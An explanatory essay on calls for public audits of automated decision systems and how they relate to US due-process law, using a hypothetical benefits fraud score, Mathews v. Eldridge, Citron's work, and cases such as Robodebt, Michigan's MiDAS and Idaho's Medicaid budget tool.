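# Public audits of automated decisions: what a requirement would need and how it relates to due process

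## What did the mathematicians ask for in 2020, and what is an algorithmic audit?

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a visit from the police. An algorithmic audit is an independent check of such software against stated expectations, done so that others can hold someone to account for the result. In a public audit, the auditor publishes the findings, and sometimes members of the public also take part in the work. In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan trace the growing calls for compulsory audits to public scandals over biased outcomes, secrecy and the misuse of data. American mathematicians made one such call in the summer of 2020.

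*Boycott collaboration with police* (Aougab, Ardila and colleagues, 2020) called on mathematicians to stop working with police departments. The letter is dated 15 June 2020, three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed it that October (volume 67, number 9, page 1293). Most of its ten authors taught at American universities. One of them, Cathy O'Neil, wrote the popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and ran ORCAA, a consultancy that audits algorithms.

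More than 1,400 researchers had joined the call by the time *Nature* reported on it that June, according to Portside's repost of the report, *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues to Boycott Police Work in Wake of Killings*. A July article in *Popular Mechanics*, reproduced by Haverford College, put the number above 1,500. All of them signed as individuals, and the authors stressed that they did not speak for their employers. The American Mathematical Society told *Nature* that it had "no official position" on mathematicians' work for the police. *Let's Take Responsibility For Our Math*, a post on a blog of the society's from the same month, urged readers to sign, but a disclaimer under the post separates the blog's opinions from the society's.

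The mathematicians objected to working with police because of what they called structural racism and brutality in American policing. They argued that mathematics gives that policing unearned credibility: "It is simply too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism." They cited a predictive policing workshop sponsored by ICERM, a mathematics research institute, as an example of how far the collaboration went. They also worried about facial recognition and machine learning, according to Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist “predictive policing” technology*.

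They singled out one company, PredPol of Santa Cruz, California, which a mathematician had co-founded. Its software suggested where in a city crime was likely on a given day, and more than fifty police departments used it in 2019. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes how the software took the previous 180 days of crime records and treated crime roughly as seismologists treat earthquakes, with first events striking at random and aftershocks clustering nearby. Critics objected that crime records partly reflect where the police already patrol, so the predictions can be self-confirming.

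PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told *Nature* in response that the company used only crimes that victims report, such as burglary and robbery. He said it never made predictions for drug crime or prostitution, where an officer's own choices shape the record, and that it already disclosed how its algorithms worked and underwent audits.

Both answers are hard to assess. Chiodo writes that PredPol's data did include incidents that officers had discovered themselves, which contradicts MacDonald, and only someone with access to the data could say who is right. Salon cites an outside test, reported by William Isaac and Andi Dixon of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, in which PredPol's algorithm was trained on old drug-crime records from Oakland. It targeted Black neighborhoods at roughly twice the rate of white ones, although estimates from health surveys put illegal drug activity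 at about the same level across racial groups. The test is good evidence of how the algorithm handles skewed records, but it is weak evidence of what the algorithm did for PredPol's customers, because MacDonald said the company left out drug crime.

The *Nature* report does not record who carried out the audits or what they tested. It does mention a 2019 external review of eight years of PredPol use by the Los Angeles police. The reviewers found it "difficult to draw conclusions" about whether the system had reduced crime.

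### The printed replies

The *Notices* printed three letters alongside the call for a boycott. The Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* describes all three as opposed to the boycott in spirit. The Collective's mathematicians support the boycott and would refuse to supply the police even with an algorithm free of racial bias. They quote their opponents in order to rebut them, so their selection may not include the opponents' strongest arguments.

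Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin objected that the boycott had no stated demands or conditions for ending, and therefore ignored what mathematics could contribute to whatever kind of law enforcement the protesters wanted. They wrote that if police software turns out to promote racist outcomes, a boycott is irresponsible because it cuts short the effort to fix the problem, and mathematicians should offer their services "with increased fervor". Their complaint about missing demands is only partly fair, because the letter did ask for things, including public audits. But nothing in Salon's account suggests that meeting those requests would end the boycott.

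Daniel Krashen, who wrote both a letter and a separate article, assumed that police patrols will continue and that somebody will decide where officers go, with or without an algorithm. He argued that mathematicians who stay away give up what influence they have over the bias that the police "can (and likely will) bring". He wanted the profession to engage with colleagues who already had expertise in the field, and he warned that attacking them would destroy the atmosphere needed for progress. Sol Garfunkel wrote the third letter, which the Collective counts among those opposing the boycott without quoting its argument.

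Much of this disagreement is about whether better mathematics can fix the faults of predictive policing. Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021), in *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing*, argue that it cannot. The two mathematicians read twenty papers on crime hotspots and took one, "Cops on the Dots", as representative. Its model gives each place in a city a density of offenders, ρ, and an attractiveness to offenders, A. The product ρA represents the amount of crime there. Sending κ officers to a place multiplies its crime by a factor d(κ), which equals 1 when there are no officers and falls towards 0 as their number grows. The planner then distributes a fixed number of officers, K, across the city to make total crime, the sum of d(κ)ρA, as small as possible.

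That sum has no term for harm that officers do. In the model, police presence only deters crime, while Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel cite research that links aggressive policing to psychological distress among the men who live with it. An audit confined to the program's arithmetic would pass a program that solved this optimization problem without error, even if it was the wrong problem to solve. This counts against Daubechies, Miller and Rudin's hope of repair, at least for this family of models.

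### The demand for audits

The letter's other main request, in Salon's paraphrase, was that any algorithm with a potential high impact receive a public audit. None of the passages that the Collective quotes from the replies objects to this. The letter also asked mathematicians to work with community groups and oversight boards, and universities to teach the ethical, legal and social implications of data science.

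The request for audits extends well beyond the police, since high-impact software is also used in welfare offices, banks and personnel departments. Mathematicians can boycott on their own by refusing the work, but auditing a system that a company or an agency keeps closed requires somebody with legal or contractual power to make the owner open it.

Neither Salon nor *Nature* reports that the letter defined "public audit" or "high impact", or that it mentioned due process, the legal rule that government must give a person fair procedure, above all notice and a chance to be heard, before taking away liberty, property or benefits. O'Neil had come close to that idea in Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), where she described algorithms as opaque mechanisms of bureaucracy that hide old biases, "usually without a system of appeal". An appeal is brought by the person the system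 has judged, while an audit usually examines the system as a whole.

### A fraud score as an example

Suppose a state agency that pays unemployment benefits buys software from a company to catch false claims. The software reads each claim and adds points for suspicious features, such as a bank account that several claimants share, or a gap between the wages a claimant reports and the wages the employer reports. The total is a fraud score from 0 to 100. When a claim scores 80 or more, a caseworker signs an order that stops payment and then opens an investigation.

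The software in this example is an automated decision system, meaning that it makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation on which an official or employee relies. The second part of the definition matters here because a person signs the order. Chiodo observes that judges question lawyers and witnesses but are very unlikely to question a computer, and that a tool for assisting decisions can easily become a tool for making them. People tend to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. A caseworker with sixty files to review may well sign the order for any case that scores 80.

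Stopping someone's benefits is also a high-impact decision, one with a serious effect on a person's liberty, income, work, housing, health, education or legal rights. The agency is the deployer, the body that uses the system to decide about people, and the company is the vendor, which builds or sells it. The two share responsibility. The vendor chose the suspicious features and the points for each, but the agency set the cut-off at 80 and decided to stop payment before the investigation rather than after it. An auditor who examined only the vendor's product would miss the two choices that hurt an honest claimant most.

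An audit of the fraud score needs an expectation to test against. Suppose the agency has promised the legislature that at least nine in ten of the claims it suspends will prove fraudulent. An auditor with no stake in the agency or the vendor reads the files for a sample of suspended claims and finds that only six in ten were fraudulent. The system has failed to meet the expectation, and the head of the agency has to answer for it. Without the promise, the agency could present six in ten as a success. InternetNZ's *Algorithmic audits*, a proposal for auditing online platforms, borrows this structure from accountancy, where an independent professional examines commercially sensitive records and gives the public an opinion with a stated degree of assurance.

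People often use "audit" for other documents that the agency might produce, such as an impact assessment. This is the agency's own forecast, usually written before it starts to use the system. The agency might predict that the software will suspend 2,000 claims a year, 200 of them by mistake. An auditor later counts the actual mistakes, and if only six in ten suspensions were correct, there were 800. An assessment can still be more useful than an audit if it leads the agency not to buy the software, because an audit comes too late to prevent the suspensions that have already happened.

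An explanation concerns a single case. The agency might tell a claimant that her score was 84 because three other claimants use her bank account. Perhaps she lives in a shelter that receives its residents' payments, in which case she can dispute that reason. She would still learn nothing about the other suspended claimants. An audit covers many cases, but even if it had found that the agency was right nine times in ten, she could not have learned from it whether the agency was right about her.

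A certificate is a statement that a system met some standard on some date. An audit may end in one, much as a financial audit ends in a signed opinion, but a certificate alone omits the figures behind the verdict. It also goes out of date when the system changes. If the agency lowers its cut-off from 80 to 70 the following month, thousands more claims may come under suspicion, and the certificate will apply to a cut-off the agency no longer uses.

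### What the demand leaves open

Which systems the mathematicians' demand covers depends on how "algorithm" is defined. O'Neil wrote in 2017 that she meant "a system trained on historical data and optimized to some definition of success". A Stanford University glossary entry, which accompanies a policy brief on algorithm audits by Metaxa and Hancock, is broader and includes any set of step-by-step instructions, even simple and fixed ones. If the vendor's staff picked the points for the fraud score by hand, the score is an algorithm under the Stanford definition but not under O'Neil's, though the claimant loses the same money either way. "Potential high impact" is also hard to apply, because a program that seems harmless, such as one that only sets the order in which caseworkers open claims, could leave a claimant waiting two months for rent money.

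Someone must also decide what an audit should test. Brown and colleagues complain that existing proposals for ethical assessment are either too general to put into practice or limited to narrow technical notions of fairness and transparency. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise warns of vague benchmarks. For the fraud score, an auditor might check how often the agency suspends honest people, whether these mistakes affect one group more than others, or whether the old cases used to set the points were proven frauds or only suspicions. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so whoever chooses the test strongly influences the result.

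Choosing an auditor is also difficult. A firm that the vendor pays has a reason to please the vendor, and the state's own inspectors may lack the technical skill. A claimants' organization has a strong reason to look hard but probably no money, and AI Now objects that audits already put the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. To learn how many real people the agency suspended by mistake, an auditor also needs the agency's case files, which contain other people's private information. Submitting invented claims and checking the scores would only show how the software treats bank accounts.

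Claimants and their lawyers would want the full list of suspicious features published, but so would anyone planning a false claim. The agency could publish error rates and withhold the points, or publish a summary and give the full findings to a court or a legislative committee. The demand for a "public" audit does not specify which of these is required. It may also have meant that the public should take part in the audit, which would require quite different arrangements.

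As Salon reports it, the demand also includes no consequence for a bad result. The agency with 800 mistaken suspensions might have to switch off the software, pay the claimants back and reopen old cases, or it might only have to post the finding on its website. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues for audits but warns that inadequate ones can obscure problems with algorithms. PredPol's chief executive, after all, cited his company's audits in its defense.

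## What does due process require when software makes the decision?

American law already restricts how a government may take a benefit away, whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to do the same. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil* explains that procedural due process, the requirement of notice and a hearing, protects people against mistaken or unjustified losses, and that whoever hears a case must be impartial. A state that follows these procedures can still cut off a fraudulent claim.

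A person can invoke the rule only if the government threatens her life, liberty or property, but courts have come to read "liberty" and "property" broadly. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, dismissed the suit of a policeman who had lost his job for political activity, because he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman." On that view, a public benefit was a privilege that the state could withdraw as it pleased. The Supreme Court largely gave up the distinction between rights and privileges in the 1960s, according to GPO's *Fourteenth Amendment Equal Protection and Other Rights* (2022), part of the federal government's annotated edition of the Constitution. A benefit that a statute promises to everyone who meets its conditions now counts as property, including the unemployment benefits in the fraud-score example.

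A damaging score may not be enough by itself to require due process. In 1971 the Court struck down a scheme that let officials label people "excessive drinkers" without a hearing and bar them from places that served alcohol. Five years later it rejected the claim of a man whose name and photograph the police had sent to merchants on a list of "active shoplifters." GPO reconciles the cases by saying that harm to reputation requires due process only when the person also loses a legal entitlement. So if the agency gave a claimant a fraud score of 84 but kept paying her, she would probably have no constitutional right to be told about it, even if other officials could see it. An audit could still examine such scores.

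### What a fair hearing includes

The Supreme Court demanded the most of an agency in 1970, when it held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the agency must tell recipients in good time why it means to stop payment. It must also let them answer in person and question the witnesses against them, with a lawyer if they hire one. Whoever decides must be impartial and must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

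The agency in the example does almost none of this. A caseworker stops the payment first and investigates afterward, and the main evidence against the claimant is a score of 84. The claimant could question the caseworker, who may know only the score. A notice with reasons would have let her reply with a letter from the shelter.

### Weighing the cost of procedure

Hearings cost money, and six years after *Goldberg* the Court decided that not everyone who loses a benefit must get a hearing first. The federal disability program had paid a man named Eldridge since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him by letter that he seemed to have recovered. He disagreed in writing, and his benefits stopped. He could still get a full hearing afterward, but the result would have taken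 more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that this process satisfied the Constitution.

Powell's opinion contains the test that courts still use in civil cases. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely the present procedure is to take that away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help. It weighs these against the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require.

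Eldridge lost on each count. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so Powell thought that a disabled worker would usually need them less than a welfare recipient needs welfare. The decision to stop benefits rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. And if recipients could keep their benefits until a hearing, nearly all of them would ask for one. Justice William Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, called the claim about need speculative. After the payments stopped, Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and they all slept in one bed. Powell reasoned about the typical recipient because he held that procedural rules should follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions."

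The agency with the fraud score has a weaker case under the same test. Unemployment benefits do not depend on poverty either, but they replace a wage that has just stopped, and a claimant living in a shelter has little else to live on. The length of the interruption matters too, so a state that reviews a suspension within a week has a better case than one that takes a year.

The agency's weakest point is its error rate, because the audit in the example found that only six in ten suspended claims were fraudulent. Fraud also depends on what a claimant knew and intended, whereas Powell distinguished disability cases from welfare cases partly because disability cases seldom depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Eldridge also received the agency's reasons, a summary of its evidence and time to reply before his money stopped. The claimant received none of these, so her procedure falls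 short of the one the Court approved in 1976.

The state would reply that waiting is expensive. Suppose benefits are $400 a week and the agency gives claimants two weeks to answer before suspending them. Of the year's 2,000 suspended claimants, 1,200 are committing fraud, and they would collect another $960,000, much of which the state would never recover. The other 800 are honest and would keep their income during those two weeks. A court would probably require a notice with reasons and a short chance to reply before the suspension, and leave the full hearing for later, though judges could reasonably disagree.

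An audit would help with the error rate, which Powell found hard to judge. The parties in *Mathews* gave him rates at which the disability program reversed its own decisions, ranging from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of one group of appealed cases. He replied that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness. His caution made sense for those figures because they depended on who chose to appeal. Recipients could also add new medical evidence later, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. An auditor who draws a random sample from all suspended claims and judges each file as it stood on the day of the suspension avoids both problems.

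### Citron's case that automation defeats these protections

Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems undermine due process in ways that twentieth-century procedures cannot repair. She started from an old distinction in American law between decisions about individuals and general rules. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver owed a hearing to property owners it had taxed based on facts particular to each of them. In 1915 it held that nobody had a right to a hearing about an across-the-board tax, because a government cannot hear everyone a general rule affects. People who object to a general rule can instead turn to politics and, in modern administrative law, to rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule becomes final.

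Citron argued that software both decides individual claims and makes rules, without the safeguards of either process. Programmers often change the rules for deciding claims when they turn them into code. Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. The state took about two years to correct that rule, although a newspaper had reported the problem.

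Citron illustrates why the mixture matters with a hypothetical sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can raise her food stamps. A caseworker enters the facts, answers a question in the program about whether she is a "beggar," and accepts the program's finding that she is not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, which a hearing could correct. Or a programmer may have wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives, in which case the state has in effect made a new rule without consulting anyone. The woman cannot tell which happened, so she does not know what to complain about.

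The fraud score raises the same difficulty. Whoever decided how many points to add for a shared bank account made a rule for everyone whose shelter handles their money, and no shelter had a chance to object.

Whether a programming mistake is legally a "rule" is debatable. Citron points out that courts look at what an agency does as well as what it announces. A federal appeals court found that an agency's supposedly optional policy was a rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. But public comment would not have caught the cancer error, since the published rule was correct and only the code was wrong. Citron accepts that an agency can fix such a mistake without a new rulemaking. Her argument works better for deliberate choices, like the points in the fraud score or the "beggar" question, which no federal or state policy required.

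Automation can also weaken notice. The Colorado system gave some people no explanation beyond "Eligibility Denied," and one family received seventy-one conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Neither the Colorado system nor a similar one in Texas kept an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. The designers chose not to include one, so even a caseworker who wanted to explain a denial could not reconstruct the reasons for it.

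### Do officials defer to the computer?

A claimant who gets a hearing may still face an official who assumes that the computer is right. Courts disqualify hearing officers for personal or financial connections with a party, but not for trusting software too much. Citron cited studies of automation bias, some of them on flight crews, in which people followed automated advice even when they suspected a malfunction. She concluded that a system in which a person reviews the computer's answer differs little in practice from a fully automated one.

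The research dates from 2008 or earlier, and studies of cockpits are indirect evidence about benefits offices. Citron added that caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas had reviewed and finalized vast numbers of wrong decisions. Her account of Colorado suggests that some of these had a cause other than too much trust in the software. Workers there typed in fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Those workers knew the computer was wrong but had no simple way to overrule it. Training may help officials who trust the software too much, but those who distrust it need the power and time to override it.

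Citron also argued that programming mistakes "happen all the time," so an agency can foresee them and provide safeguards in advance. Her argument responds to a possible defense that coding errors are accidents for which the state need only pay compensation afterward. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that compensation afterward was enough when prison guards lost a prisoner's mail-order materials, because no hearing could have prevented a random act of negligence.

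### Why one examination can serve every case

Suppose the claimant wants to prove at her hearing that the software gives too many points for shared bank accounts. She needs an expert to analyze the program, which would cost $150,000. The suspension has cost her perhaps $1,000 in late fees and borrowing, even if the state eventually pays the missing benefits. A judge who applies the *Mathews* test to her case alone will compare $150,000 with $1,000 and refuse her the expert.

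But suppose the points for shared accounts cause 300 of the 800 mistaken suspensions each year. Once the expert finds the fault, the vendor can correct it for everybody at almost no further cost. The correction prevents $300,000 of harm in the first year, twice the price of the examination. If an examination costs *F* and each prevented mistake is worth *b*, the examination pays for itself after preventing *F*/*b* mistakes, or 150 in this example. Citron argued in terms of fixed costs that a test applied to a single case includes the whole cost of examining the software but only a tiny part of the benefit.

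Ordinary hearings are different because the agency must pay for each one. If a hearing costs $300, 2,000 hearings cost $600,000 and 4,000 cost $1.2 million. The benefit also doubles, so the number of cases does not affect whether hearings are worth having. Citron's example is *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which nine students had faced temporary suspension from school. The Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for them because schools would then have had to hold such hearings for every later suspension.

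Citron was writing about expert testimony at a hearing, but her arithmetic is an even better argument for an audit. If all 300 claimants hired their own experts, they would spend $45 million to find the same fault 300 times. In practice, none would, because each would be paying $150,000 to avoid $1,000 of harm. A public body could pay for one audit and apply the result to every claim.

These numbers apply only if the examination finds the fault. If the chance of finding it is only one in three, the expected benefit falls to $100,000 a year, and the audit would not pay for itself until halfway through the second year. Changes to the software have a larger effect on the result. Citron wrote that once experts have corrected a problem, nobody needs to pay for that correction again. That is true, but a system that keeps changing has to be checked repeatedly. If the vendor issued a new version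 every three months and each one needed a full examination, the agency would spend $600,000 a year to prevent $300,000 of harm. It would need a cheaper check for routine updates.

Courts would not have to abandon the *Mathews* test to add up benefits over many cases, since the test already lets them add up costs that way. Powell considered what hearings would cost if the government had to offer them "in all cases," and he judged the risk of error across the whole program. Evidence is the harder problem, because one claimant's lawyer can rarely show how many other people the same fault has hurt.

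### The remedies Citron proposed

For individuals, Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail that records each rule it applied and who entered each fact. Agencies could then write notices that give the real reasons for a decision. She also wanted agencies to train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Courts, she argued, should weigh the cost of examining a system against the errors that doing so would prevent in all future cases.

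To replace the lost rulemaking procedures, she proposed that vendors publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the federal "No Fly" list. Under her proposal, agencies would test a system before launch, during its introduction and whenever policy changes, using invented cases for which independent policy experts have already worked out the correct outcomes. Public boards would have a say in design and testing. She also advised agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion, such as whether a person's circumstances excuse a missed deadline.

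Citron described her approach as partly "inquisitorial," meaning that officials look for errors themselves instead of waiting for two opposing parties to expose them. This is close to an audit, and it corrects a lopsided incentive she noticed in the "No Fly" system, because an auditor can count both the threats the software misses and the people it wrongly stops. If a terrorist boards a plane, the government will study why the software missed him, but if the software stops a four-year-old, as happened in one case, probably nobody will investigate.

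Her testing method suits systems like Colorado's, where a statute determines the right answer. An expert can look up whether a pregnant woman qualifies for Medicaid and check whether the program gives the same answer. But no statute determines how many points a shared bank account should add to a fraud score. To find out whether the points are sensible, someone has to compare the scores of many past claims with what investigators later established.

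### Proof that everyone faced the same rule

"Accountable Algorithms" (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes a different safeguard, called procedural regularity. An agency would fix its decision rule before it knew whose cases would come up, and could later prove that it had applied that rule to each person. Cryptographic methods can prove this without revealing the rule.

With this safeguard, the agency could not secretly add points for a claimant who had complained to a newspaper, or lower the cut-off for one neighborhood. The safeguard would also help an auditor confirm that the version being examined is the one that decided the claims.

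But a bad rule can pass this test. The Colorado program could have applied its unlawful income limit to every cancer patient in the state, and a proof of procedural regularity would have confirmed that it treated them all alike. Similarly, the agency could prove that every claimant with a shared bank account received the same extra points. The shelter resident objects that a shared account is poor evidence of fraud in her situation, and a proof of consistency wouldn't show whether she is right.

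### Is there a right to a human decision?

Another response is to demand that a person make the decision. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Wisconsin's highest court moved in this direction in 2016 when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

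Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to have a person decide instead of a machine. The grounds were that people might make fewer mistakes across the whole population, that an individual might have an interest in taking part in the decision and offering reasons, that a machine might fail to consider each person individually or to reason properly, and that machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power. He also thought the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because both involve people, but at different stages.

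Two cases in his introduction support different conclusions about human judgment. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and people choosing where to dig found far fewer. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Flint is good evidence against assuming that people are more accurate than software. Taylor's case shows the value of a person who can investigate a disputed result, and an agency can provide one without having people make every first decision.

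The fraud score example also suggests that a right to a human decision might achieve little. A caseworker already signs each suspension, so the agency could say that a human decides, even if the caseworker approves every high score without checking anything else.

Huq would limit machine decisions in other ways. An agency should not use a machine when it has nothing measurable to predict, as when no good measure of job performance exists, or when the decision requires a moral judgment. For other decisions, he proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision," which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so about 80 percent of the claims given an 80 percent chance of fraud prove fraudulent. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. If the agency in the example treats a score of 80 as an 80 percent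 chance of fraud, its software fails even the statistical requirement, because only 60 percent of the claims scoring 80 or more were fraudulent.

A claimant could not discover this from her own file. Somebody has to compare many scores with their outcomes, so Huq's right would depend on audits or something similar. Even a well-calibrated score would leave some honest people without money. If 100 claims were each given an 80 percent chance of fraud and the software were exactly right, 20 of the claimants would still be innocent, and the score could not show which ones. They would need notice and a hearing to establish that, which Huq's inclusion of due process seems to allow for.

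### Why private companies are different

Constitutional due process applies to only some of the algorithms that the mathematicians wanted audited. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, and the Supreme Court has said that it "erects no shield against merely private conduct." The constitutional limits on the federal government do not cover private conduct either. In the fraud-score example, the vendor is a private company, but the state stops the payments, so the claimant can assert her rights against the state. If a bank used similar software to refuse her a loan, the Constitution would not entitle her to an explanation.

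Duties on private companies therefore have to come from statutes. GPO notes that many federal laws forbid discrimination by private parties, and that these generally rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, provides something like notice by giving a rejected loan applicant the right to a statement of the specific reasons. She may learn that the lender thought her income too low or her debts too high, and can correct any mistake she sees, but the act does not give her a hearing before an impartial official. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software has no constitutional claim to reasons, a hearing or an audit.

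## What went wrong in the cases that reached courts and regulators?

In the fraud-score example, a claimant loses her income because somebody chose the points badly, and she cannot find that out. Real agencies and companies have done much the same. Some wrote a wrong rule into their software or built the software from bad data. Others relied on scores that nobody outside the vendor could check, failed to tell people about a change that affected them, or let the software act without real review by a person.

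The eight cases here show which faults an auditor could have found in advance. They can't be used to estimate how often automated decision systems fail, because they are known only through lawsuits and complaints.

| System | Main fault | Legal ground | Would an audit before use have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Wrong rule | No statute allowed the calculation | Yes, with a few payslips |
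| MiDAS, Michigan | Wrong rule, poor notice, no real human review | Due process | Yes |
| Medicaid budgets, Idaho | Wrong data, secret scoring materials | Due process | Yes |
| Home-care hours, Arkansas | No notice, mistakes in the code | State rulemaking law | The mistakes, yes |
| Teacher scores, Houston | Unverifiable score | Due process | Only with the vendor's cooperation |
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | Unverifiable score | Due process (the claim failed) | In part |
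| SyRI, Netherlands | Unverifiable score, no notice | Right to private life | The missing notice, yes |
| Driver deactivation, Uber | No human review, poor notice | GDPR | Yes |

### Wrong rules in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australia calculates these benefits by the fortnight, so a person can earn wages for half the year, claim for the other half and owe nothing. The tax office's records usually showed only what each employer had paid the person over the year. The software divided that figure across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

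Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and the government deducts 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. (The real rates were more complicated.) A man works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. He then loses his job and correctly collects $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The software averages his $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If he had earned that much each fortnight, the government would have deducted $450 from each payment. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850, although he owes nothing.

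He could clear himself by producing payslips, but some of these debts went back years, and if he didn't reply, the debt stood. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. A judge of that court, approving a settlement in 2021, said the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

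An auditor could have found the error by comparing twenty averaged debts with payslips. But some officials already knew about the problem. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the plan did not fit the law. Officials might have set aside a confidential audit as they did that advice. A published audit would have given the first people who received debt notices something to show a court.

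Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks when she was drawing benefits.

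The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not answer within about ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS made about 40,000 findings of fraud without any human involvement before the agency stopped the practice in 2015. The state later reviewed them and found that 85 percent were wrong. (The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of some of these cases.) The state also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which an employee was involved, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much human review reduced errors. Even so, a 44 percent error rate is too high for that review to count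 as a safeguard.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million. A trial run on a few hundred old claims, with a person checking each accusation, would have exposed the system's high error rate within weeks.

### Wrong data in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Software sets a yearly limit on what the state will spend on each person. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a computer. The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living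 situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs.

The state calculated these amounts from old records. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote in 2016, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, that the department started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems, and one record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software ultimately used 733 records.

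Winmill's figures show that 79 percent of the original 3,512 records went unused. He wrote that the share was 66 percent, which is correct only if the count starts after the first 1,300 records were removed.

The state replied that the remaining sample was still large enough to be statistically significant, but if the lost records differ from the surviving ones, the amounts will be wrong however many survive. The state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented after a change in its record-keeping.

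The department's own staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent of participants got an inadequate budget, which would be roughly 360 to 540 people. When the state still allowed participants to ask for a human review, reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. Like the reversal rates in *Mathews*, that figure depends on who chose to ask, so it does not mean that 62 percent of all budgets were too low. But the state had no better figure, because it had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. It also knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it.

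A manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool, but its lawyers advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit. A legal duty to audit would have required the department to test the tool anyway.

Appeals did little to correct the errors. Officials gave no reasons when they denied a request for a higher budget, and hearing officers had no authority to change a budget themselves. Participants could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities but could not copy it or use it at the hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. Winmill observed that a few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

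He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property and violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to let participants use the scoring materials, find each of them a competent helper, define the standard for deciding appeals, and improve the tool and test it regularly. The order for regular testing comes close to requiring an audit, though not an independent one, since the department would do the testing under a plan it drew up with the plaintiffs' lawyers.

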